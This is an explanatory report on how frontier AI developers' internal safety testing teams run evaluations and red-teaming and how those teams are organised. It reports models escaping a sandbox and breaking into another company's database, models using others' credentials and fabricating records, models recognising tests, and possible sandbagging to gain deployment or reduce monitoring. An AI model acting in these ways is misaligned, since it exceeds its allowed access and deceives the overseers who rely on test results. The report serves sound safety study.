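# Internal safety testing teams at frontier AI developers

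## What an internal safety testing team is

An internal safety testing team is a group of employees at an AI company whose main job is to test the company's own models for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. This report covers the teams at frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are the best known. Their testers check, for instance, whether a model could break into a computer network unaided, hide a mistake from the person it is working for, or help an amateur make a pathogen.

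Developers need testers because a model's abilities come from training rather than line-by-line programming, so staff learn what a new model can do largely by trying it. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model into every possible situation, so its researchers rely on a limited set of tests and observations as stand-ins. Outside organisations do some of this work, but companies do much of it themselves, as Sweta Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026).

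### The vocabulary of testing

An *evaluation*, or eval, is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. It usually consists of fixed tasks and a scoring rule, so that staff can run it again on the next model and compare the results. *Red-teaming* is an open-ended search for ways a model can cause harm or be made to cause it, carried out by people or programs acting as adversaries. The word comes from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates real attackers. Red-teamers often find a new kind of failure first, and their colleagues then build an evaluation to measure how common it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies above and Microsoft, describes this sequence in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

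A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. *Elicitation* is the effort to draw out the most a model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: rewording the prompt, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and connecting it to software that supplies tools such as internet access. After about a year of testing, the institute's staff thought they were still a long way from being able to claim that they had drawn out the most a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

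For many dangers, the key measure is *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. In an example the Forum gives from biology, one group gets a frontier model, a control group gets only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference in performance between the groups is an estimate of the added risk.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, and the help is meaningful compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering or synthesis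 without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development and commits to halting development until it has specified them.

Other developers use their own terms. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added a further set called tracked capability levels. Anthropic's first policy grouped the required safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. People can interpret the wording of a threshold differently, and in April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research ability after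 readers noted that the language could be clearer.

A *safeguard* is a measure that keeps a dangerous ability from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output, monitoring its use or limiting who has access. Testers examine a model with its safeguards off, to find the most it can do, and with them on, to see whether they work. The developer's *safety framework* is its written policy on which risks it tests for, what its thresholds are and who decides. A *system card* is the report the developer publishes with a model, including the safety test results.

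*Internal deployment* means use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next: research in sealed-off computing environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, draws attention to companies' use of their unreleased models for AI research itself.

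A model can cause harm before it is released. The newsletter Transformer reported in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into a database at another company, Hugging Face. One was an unreleased model, and another was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails, which was not available to the public.

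*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's own risk report on a Claude model. Its main disagreement was that the model may have recognised the tests of its behaviour, which would weaken their results. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use. OpenAI found a case of the reverse, in which models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is for) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

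### Functions that resemble it

Several other groups in and around a developer do work that an outsider could mistake for safety testing, but they answer different questions for different people.

| Function | Question it answers | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety testing | What harm could this model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Those who decide on training and release |
| Alignment research | How can we make models behave as intended? | Those who train models, and other researchers |
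| Content moderation | Who is misusing the service now, and what should we block? | Those who run the service, and its users |
| Computer security | Can anyone steal or damage our systems, data or models? | The company and its customers |
| Internal audit | Do the company's risk controls work, testing included? | The board |
| External evaluation | Do the developer's claims stand up? | Governments, the public and the developer |

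Internal safety testing is hardest to separate from alignment research. Anthropic says its Frontier Red Team "stress-tests AI systems" to learn the full extent of their capabilities, while its Alignment team works to understand the risks of models and develops ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". Understanding risks requires measurement, so the Alignment team's work also includes testing. OpenAI's alignment evaluations similarly check whether a model gets round an explicit denial or misleads users about an obstacle. It makes sense to classify people by task, with those who measure misbehaviour counted as testers and those who invent training methods to reduce it counted as alignment researchers. The size of an "alignment team" is therefore a poor guide to how many testers a company has.

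Testers often need to work without the blocks that content moderators want in place for live traffic. When Anthropic had biosecurity experts probe its model in 2023, it gave them a separate interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools of its public products. The two groups still depend on each other, because testers use the misuse that moderators see after release to decide what to look for next.

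Safety testing can be confused with computer security, mostly because both use the term "red teaming". OpenAI lists red teaming among the checks on its security controls, where it means attacking the company's defences. But the two jobs have partly merged since the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, which tests both the company's containment and the models' abilities.

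Internal audit checks the checkers on the board's behalf; the nearest equivalent in OpenAI's governance framework is a provision for legal and compliance reviews.

External evaluators may use the same methods as internal testers, and sometimes the same materials, but they add independence. The AI Security Institute argues that outsiders can verify a company's claims without a conflict of interest and find weaknesses that its staff missed, though it considers the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. Outsiders usually have less access than internal testers, but this is changing. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is a step towards embedded evaluators, who test with continuing access inside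 a company. One of the four, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

### Origins, 2022–2023

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to attack GPT-4, which it had not yet released. The 41 recruits were researchers and professionals from fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model and versions with safeguards still in development. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* describes this exercise and one at Microsoft, which learned of GPT-4 that October. More than 20 Microsoft specialists first explored the raw model without a fixed list of risks. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4, in weekly sprints and found risks that were not on the first round's list. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, whose methods have since changed.

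Both efforts gathered people for a particular model or product, whereas Anthropic began moving towards a more permanent team in July 2023. Days after joining voluntary commitments at the White House to internal and external security testing, it published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a report on six months of work and more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. Anthropic and the experts defined which information was dangerous and how someone would have to combine it to do harm. The experts then probed the model at length, and Anthropic built repeatable evaluations from the results. The model often produced expert-level knowledge in some areas, but not in most. Anthropic judged the effect on a would-be attacker "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and announced that it was building a team to continue the work. Later that year the UK Government included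 evaluations and red-teaming in a list of nine emerging safety processes for frontier developers. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), which drew on a year of work across four model releases.

### Hard cases

The definition depends on employment and on a person's main task, and real arrangements strain both.

A researcher who designs a test for deception and also trains the model that will face it belongs to the testing team only if testing is the larger part of the job. Contact with training does not disqualify anyone. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour during training and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run, and Anthropic, in its advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, tells applicants that they will shape training decisions with their findings. Combining the two jobs carries a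 known risk, since a model that has seen the test questions in training can pass by recognising them.

Paid experts who work under staff direction extend an internal effort, but they are not employees, and the staff who direct them should be counted as the team. For example, OpenAI chose the 41 experts who attacked GPT-4, their fields and the versions of the model they saw. An outside firm that designs and runs its own tests remains an external evaluator even when the developer pays it, although payment may make it less independent. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, distinguishes the private evaluations it runs for AI developers from the public ones it funds separately, over which it says it keeps full editorial control. This is a vendor's description of itself, but it is useful to ask any paid tester about the same distinction.

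Software now does much of the searching for failures. In an early version, Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and an automated scorer to judge the answers, and collected roughly 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. OpenAI now runs "auditor agents", AI programs that alter a task, observe the model's response and adjust their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. OpenAI staff validate such findings and turn them into new evaluations. If a company simply ran a test suite on every model and nobody was responsible for it, the company would be testing without a testing team. It might then satisfy a legal duty to test but still fail a duty to keep testers. The suite would also become outdated, because newer models may easily recognize a test environment as artificial even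 if it seemed realistic to earlier ones.

Sometimes a product team tests its own feature. Bing Chat's testers came from law, policy, engineering, research and security across Microsoft, and most of them presumably did the testing in addition to another job. If so, the exercise was red-teaming without an internal safety testing team, because the definition depends on who does the testing and not on how well they do it. Product teams are still hard to replace, because many risks appear only once a model is built into a particular application, and a central team that tests the model on its own will miss them.

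### Three questions about such teams

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that these reports often do not show that the teams test well. It says the companies publish strong-looking scores on dangerous tasks without explaining why those scores indicate safety, and that weak elicitation makes the models look less capable than they are.

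An internal safety testing team may not be able to act on what it finds. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, and resigned in October 2026. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson writes that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and blames their culture more than any specific rule. His resignation shows that a person can be responsible for reporting the test results and still think the company's course unacceptable, though one resignation does not establish how OpenAI makes decisions.

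A *team mandate* would legally require a developer to maintain a dedicated internal testing team. This differs from a duty to run tests, publish results or submit to an outside audit, and much of the public argument concerns those other duties. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) is a typical example. The AI Security Institute had found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert red-teaming and then could not properly verify OpenAI's fix, and the editorial objected to a private company "grading its own homework". That objection is a reason to give outsiders more power, but it supports a team mandate only if we also assume that outsiders cannot do the job without capable testers inside the company.

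## How an internal test is run, from threat model to verdict

A test cycle begins with a specific way a model could contribute to harm and ends with a judgement about whether the developer needs more safeguards. Nearly every step depends on something companies rarely give outsiders, such as a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) or a version that has not learned to refuse requests.

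| Step | What testers do | What insiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describe who could cause harm, how, and what stands in their way today | Plans for the model's training, tools and release |
| Tasks | Turn those obstacles into problems that a model can safely attempt | Training data, to check that the model has not seen the answers |
| Elicitation | Get the model to perform at its best | Versions without refusal training, and the means to train them further |
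| Running | Repeat the tasks, often on several versions | Unreleased checkpoints and plenty of computing power |
| Scoring | Grade the answers and look at how the model reached them | Full logs, including the model's written reasoning |
| Threshold | Judge whether the ability is great enough to call for safeguards | Results for other unreleased models, and details too dangerous to publish |
| Safeguards | Try to get past refusals, filters and monitoring | The design of each layer, and the power to switch it off |
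| Report | Write up the evidence and the verdict | The unedited results |

METR (2026) had much less to work with when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It ran five tasks over 10 business days through an API, which let it send prompts to the model and receive replies. METR looked at how much the model might speed up AI research and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

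### Choosing a threat and writing the tasks

Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, is a good example of the whole cycle. It is no longer the company's newest model, since *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Anthropic tests for two chemical and biological threats. In the first, CB-1, someone with basic technical training uses the model to make a known weapon. In the second, CB-2, a well-resourced team uses it to develop a new one. For CB-1, testers can write questions with known answers and count how many the model gets right, because a beginner needs help with known procedures. For CB-2, they have to set open-ended problems and find specialists to grade the attempts, because a skilled team already knows those procedures but may lack the judgement of a rare specialist.

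The UK's AI Security Institute has set out rules for this step. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the prompts should sound like a beginner's, and testers can take them from recorded conversations with real beginners. The tasks should cover the whole route to harm, because the institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a harmless proxy task and ask experts whether success at it predicts success at the dangerous one.

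In 2026, Anthropic narrowed the CB-2 threat model from models that give threat actors significant help to only those that can stand in for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls this a weakening, because a model could help threat actors in many other ways and still not count. The narrower wording is easier to test, since specialists can say whether a model could replace them. But the verdict now depends on the assumption that a lack of expertise is what holds threat actors back, which no test of the model can check.

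### Getting the model's best performance

When a model refuses to plan a propaganda campaign, testers learn about its safeguards but not how good the plan would have been. Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, in a simulated covert influence operation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the variant did better than Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's most capable model earlier that year.

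Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. If testers improve their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the score partly reflects that practice as well as the model's ability. The AI Security Institute keeps separate tasks for practice and for measurement. It also puts more effort into elicitation when the attackers of concern are motivated and well funded.

Time limits how much of this testers can do. In its early work, the institute sorted tests into tiers. Automated tests took a few days. If they found something worrying, staff spent a week or two on manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, and the most serious cases could take several weeks. The weakness of this approach is that when a quick test misses an ability, testers don't go on to the slower test that might have found it. The schedule was an outside tester's and dates from before 2025, but a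 company approaching a release date faces the same problem.

Internal teams can test a model during training and compare versions, which someone with API access to only the finished model cannot do. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic on a check for hidden refusals and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of the final model and two partly trained snapshots, then had another model grade them.

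### Scoring, and the arithmetic of a clean result

Some tasks are easy to score. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to find a piece of text hidden on a target computer, and a program checks whether the model found it. For open-ended answers, experts write a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain, and a language model uses it to grade the answers. The AI Security Institute calibrates these automatic graders against scores from human experts.

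Suppose that the model fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 10 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 26%, so the testers cannot rule out that it succeeds one time in four. If it fails 60 out of 60, the bound is about 5%.

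An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The table shows the same calculation for test runs of different lengths.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
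| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 4.9% |

Even if a model fails a task 60 times in a row, it could still be likely to succeed at least once for someone who tries 20 times. Showing with 95% confidence that this person's chance of success is below 5% would take nearly 1,200 consecutive failures. Running that many attempts is feasible for a short automated task, but not for one that needs a biologist to grade every answer.

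Real attempts are not independent. A model may fail for the same reason every time, so that persistence gains the attacker little, or the attacker may learn from each failure and become more likely to succeed. It also matters whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when a break-in has worked, whereas a novice with 20 different laboratory protocols may have no idea which is right.

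### A trial with human beginners

A human uplift trial can test whether a novice would manage the work by hand, which written questions cannot show. The largest public trial on beginners in this kind of biology comes from outside the developers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous topics.

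Both groups spent eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or human guidance, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors graded the results without knowing who had used AI.

The primary endpoint was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

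Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks of the trial in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and they chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the primary result. There were other signs of a small benefit. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

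The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026. Developers would struggle to run a similar trial for every release, because the laboratory work took eight weeks and new models can come out closer together than that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and the company published two more cards for new models on 1 and 22 September.

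### From scores to a verdict

The AI Security Institute's aim is to define in advance which results would put a model over a threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 decision does not work like this. The tests that it ran on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 give a good idea of the evidence. An online summary of that model's system card, *Section 2*, lists these results:

- At least 12 experts red-teamed the model and gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift. It saved them meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights.
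- In a trial on virology protocols, the mean number of critical failures was 4.3, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol.
- In a trial on catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that had both gained a lot from the model and was likely to succeed.
- On long-form virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.94.

The model did well on defined tasks, but it was bad at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones and tended to over-engineer. Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but no formula connects them to the verdict. An average of 4.3 critical failures, for example, doesn't determine whether the threshold should be four, two or zero.

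The decision became harder with later models. In June 2026 Anthropic considered it much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. The company kept the same verdict, with some uncertainty, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It then judged Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the whole set of tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

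Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having the CB-1 capability and gives it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A developer can do this without proving that the model would actually enable a beginner to build a working weapon. It is the cautious choice when the safeguards already exist.

Anthropic had used the same kind of comparison for Opus 5 in July. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thought it made sense there. He was less happy with the autonomy tests, which he called fully saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Comparison is quick and often sound, but a mistake about the reference model carries over to every model measured against it. A series of modest improvements could also add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming. The remedy is to measure models against the threshold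 itself from time to time, using new tests that the latest models still fail.

For AI research, Anthropic relied partly on records that outsiders don't have. Its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and the company judged that Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing its research staff.

### Testing the safeguards and writing the report

After measuring what a model can do, testers check how hard it is for the wrong person to use those capabilities. They need to examine each layer of protection separately, including the model's own refusals and the safeguards around it. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that acts through software tools) without the additional safeguards used in production. Of the models in the comparison, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks, but it refused malicious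 requests least often. Its safety in use therefore depends heavily on the outer layers, including the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

Anthropic found these safeguards about as robust as the ones on Fable 5.1, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around them). It still temporarily set a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers flag. Testers also have to measure these false alarms, because a filter that blocked every request would pass any test that only checked whether harmful requests were blocked.

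The report comes last. The developer may also get to edit outside contributions to it. METR drafted its own summary for the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The verdict then goes to the people who decide on release, who may or may not be the testers' managers.

### Weak elicitation

Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time rare harmful actions for the greatest effect. According to Mowshowitz, poor elicitation undermined the company's confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test. He would assume from then on that future models have the ability. This is a sensible default, but a developer that applied it everywhere would add safeguards against dangers that do not exist.

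The threat model determines how much elicitation is enough. Many of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues struggled to get accurate answers about DNA cloning from the models. That made the trial more realistic, because a real beginner would struggle too, but the same weak elicitation would be a serious flaw in a test for CB-2.

### Evaluation awareness

In 2025, models were already good at spotting tests. Researchers from MATS, a training programme in AI safety, and the evaluator Apollo Research gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. But the models too often mistook real conversations for tests.

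OpenAI reported in December 2026 that each new generation of its models detects more often that it is being tested. The clues include made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Building a test from real, anonymised conversations does not fully solve this, because the model can still notice that the tools are simulated.

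OpenAI's finding that models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests comes from a study that two of its researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November. They compared six models in a test and in similar real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the results:

- The gap appeared in all six models and ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.
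- In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.
- When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time.

A model's interpretation of what was being tested seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. This finding is not conclusive, because the researchers could only roughly match test cases to real ones and studied only six models. Still, it undermines the common assumption that noticing a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

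In tests for dangerous abilities, the worry is instead that a model could recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which testers call sandbagging. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its analysis. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks a model could underperform because a person instructed it to, or by itself, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. The leading developers tie their safeguards to thresholds, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out, so a falsely low score could leave a dangerous model with too little protection.

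Anthropic's search through 1,000 transcripts checked for sandbagging. Mowshowitz argues that the search is weak because it relies on the intention to sandbag appearing in models' visible reasoning. That may stop working just when sandbagging becomes a serious danger. Comparing a model with partly trained snapshots offers some further protection, because an unexplained drop in a score between versions would be a reason to look closer.

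### Single replies and long conversations

Many safety tests consist of one harmful request and one reply. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that such tests miss harm that builds up over several turns. Business Standard describes one of its examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks innocent, but together they amount to preparation for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends letting the conversation continue and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

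The company also criticises the practice of scoring models by counting refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score but leave people without the kind answer and directions to human help they need.

Single-request and multi-turn tests can give quite different results, as they did for Opus 5.5. With single requests, the model did slightly worse than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances. Over several turns, it did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations, changes that the single-request tests did not show.

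### Models testing models

People are too slow to test large numbers of long conversations, so developers increasingly use models instead. One model plays the user and adapts to what the tested model says, and another grades the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit of this kind as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit covers roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents.

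Anthropic warns that AI judges can overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers and favour models from their own developer. The last bias is a problem for Anthropic because its models grade each other. A judge may also pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though harmful instructions follow. In August 2026 Anthropic tested how well a model could judge proposals for safety research, and the model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Grading proposals is harder than spotting a dangerous reply, so the result is little evidence of how well models do routine scoring, but it suggests that they are not ready to decide what is worth testing.

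OpenAI's auditor agents look for failures that nobody has written a test for. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина reports in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* that what the agents find depends on their access and resources, and does not show how often a problem occurs in real use. OpenAI therefore combines the agents with fixed tests and with monitoring during training and internal use.

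Models now appear to do most of the behavioural testing by volume, and much of the first round of grading. People still choose the threats, check surprising results and make the hardest judgements. In biology, these people are a handful of specialists, and a company can't hire more as quickly as it can run more copies of a model.

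## Where the testers sit in the company

A company with only a few biology specialists has to decide whether to group them with its other testers or spread them among the teams that build its models. The choice affects how soon testers hear about a change to a model, who sees their results, and who can tell them to hurry.

### Three structures

In a *central team*, everyone who tests for dangerous abilities works for one manager, outside the teams that train models and build products. Under *distributed testing*, each of those teams has its own testers, who report to the team's manager. A *mixed structure* has specialists in several teams and a central owner who sets common standards and combines the findings.

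The main advantage of a central team is that somebody sees all the results. Two findings can each look tolerable alone but be alarming together. Suppose a cyber specialist finds that a model is good at breaking out of isolated environments, and a colleague who studies behaviour finds that it often ignores warnings. They would probably hear about each other's work within days if they shared a central team, whereas in separate teams they might first learn of it from the system card.

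Errors also add up across subjects. Suppose a model has three dangers, and a different specialist tests for each one, with a 5% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one danger gets through is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. Each specialist can truthfully report a 5% risk of error, and only someone responsible for all three would notice that the company is accepting a 14% risk. That person can also reduce it, for example by moving people and computing power to the subject with the weakest tests.

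A central team's weakness is its distance from engineering. Its testers may learn late that the training data or planned tools have changed, and spend scarce time testing a version the engineers have already replaced. They are also easier to ignore. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes the danger that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them.

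With distributed testing, the testers hear about changes as they happen, and the engineer who can fix a problem may sit at the next desk. They also see the model inside the product, where some risks first appear. But their loyalty is divided. If a tester wants three more weeks to draw out a model's abilities and the launch is in two, the request goes to a manager who is responsible for the launch date and also writes the tester's performance review. Over a few launches, testers learn which requests are welcome, without anyone ordering them to go easy. Standards can also diverge between teams. For example, one team may give its model 10 attempts at a task while another allows 100, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

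A mixed structure can keep testers close to the developers while giving a central owner an overview, but that owner depends on people who report to someone else. It works if the owner can read the full logs, question a test's design and have a team rerun it. An owner who receives only summaries can't tell whether a test found no problems because there were none or because it was done carelessly. Testing is then still distributed in practice, with more paperwork.

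Which team the testers belong to and whom that team reports to are separate matters. A company can keep all its testers together and still put them under the executive responsible for training the models. The testers then keep their overview, but the executive, rather than the testers, has divided loyalties. OpenAI changed both the team and the reporting line in the summer of 2026, and much of the commentary treated the two changes as one.

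### Anthropic, and the limits of comparison

Anthropic divides testing between at least two teams, the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment team. The Frontier Red Team can take its findings to the engineers, since those findings are meant to shape training decisions.

Anthropic publishes one system card that covers biology, hacking, autonomy and behaviour. Somebody has to combine the work of different teams to produce it, which suggests a mixed structure. How well this structure works depends on how much that person can demand of the teams, and the card's quality is only indirect evidence of that authority.

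Published thresholds alone are not enough to place Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI in any of the three groups. Outsiders would also need to know who manages the testers, whether that manager is responsible for launch dates, and who signs the combined result. A leaked memo and a series of departures have made much of this information public for OpenAI.

### OpenAI's central team, 2023–2025

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023. That December, it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which gave the team a formal role and created a Safety Advisory Group to work alongside it, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

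The team was to score each model in several risk categories, from low to critical, once after training and again after developers had tried to reduce the risks. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that a model's overall score was its highest score in any category. This rule suits a central team, because somebody has to collect every score to find the highest. The rule would miss a danger that arose from a combination of two medium risks, so the team's members still needed to talk to each other.

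Preparedness was never OpenAI's only safety group. A Safety Systems team already worked on reducing the risks of models in public use. In an update on its voluntary commitments in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a division of labour among several groups:

- The Preparedness team identified, forecast and measured dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risks.
- Safety and alignment research teams worked on making models reliable and getting them to follow human intent.
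- Platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored models in use, acted against abuse, and passed what they learned back to the other teams.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group drew its members from across the company and assessed risk levels and safeguards. OpenAI therefore had a central team for catastrophic risks within a structure that already seemed mixed.

Responsibility then shifted towards the committee. In 2025 the head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down and became what he described as an intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had recently restructured its safety organisation and consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". The group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years.

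A committee can provide oversight, but it does not run tests. OpenAI describes the group's members as leaders from different functions, so they presumably have other jobs, and they depend on what the testers report to them. From 2025, the people who measured catastrophic risk and the people who oversaw the framework were in different bodies. That separation came more than a year before the first report that Preparedness had ended.

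On paper, the Preparedness team still had its own head. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written before the changes of July 2026, lists the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems separately among those who may propose amendments. The division between the two was less clear in practice. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) includes the company's preparedness evaluations in the work of Johannes Heidecke, who led Safety Systems.

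### The teams that OpenAI closed

Between 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI closed three other groups whose responsibilities included safety. Press reports often list them with Preparedness, although they did different work.

| Team | Main work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on how to control AI systems far more capable than people | Closed in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that matches people at most tasks | Closed in October 2024 |
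| Mission Alignment | Apparently a successor to Superalignment | Closed in February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Measurement of catastrophic risks | Disputed since August 2026 |

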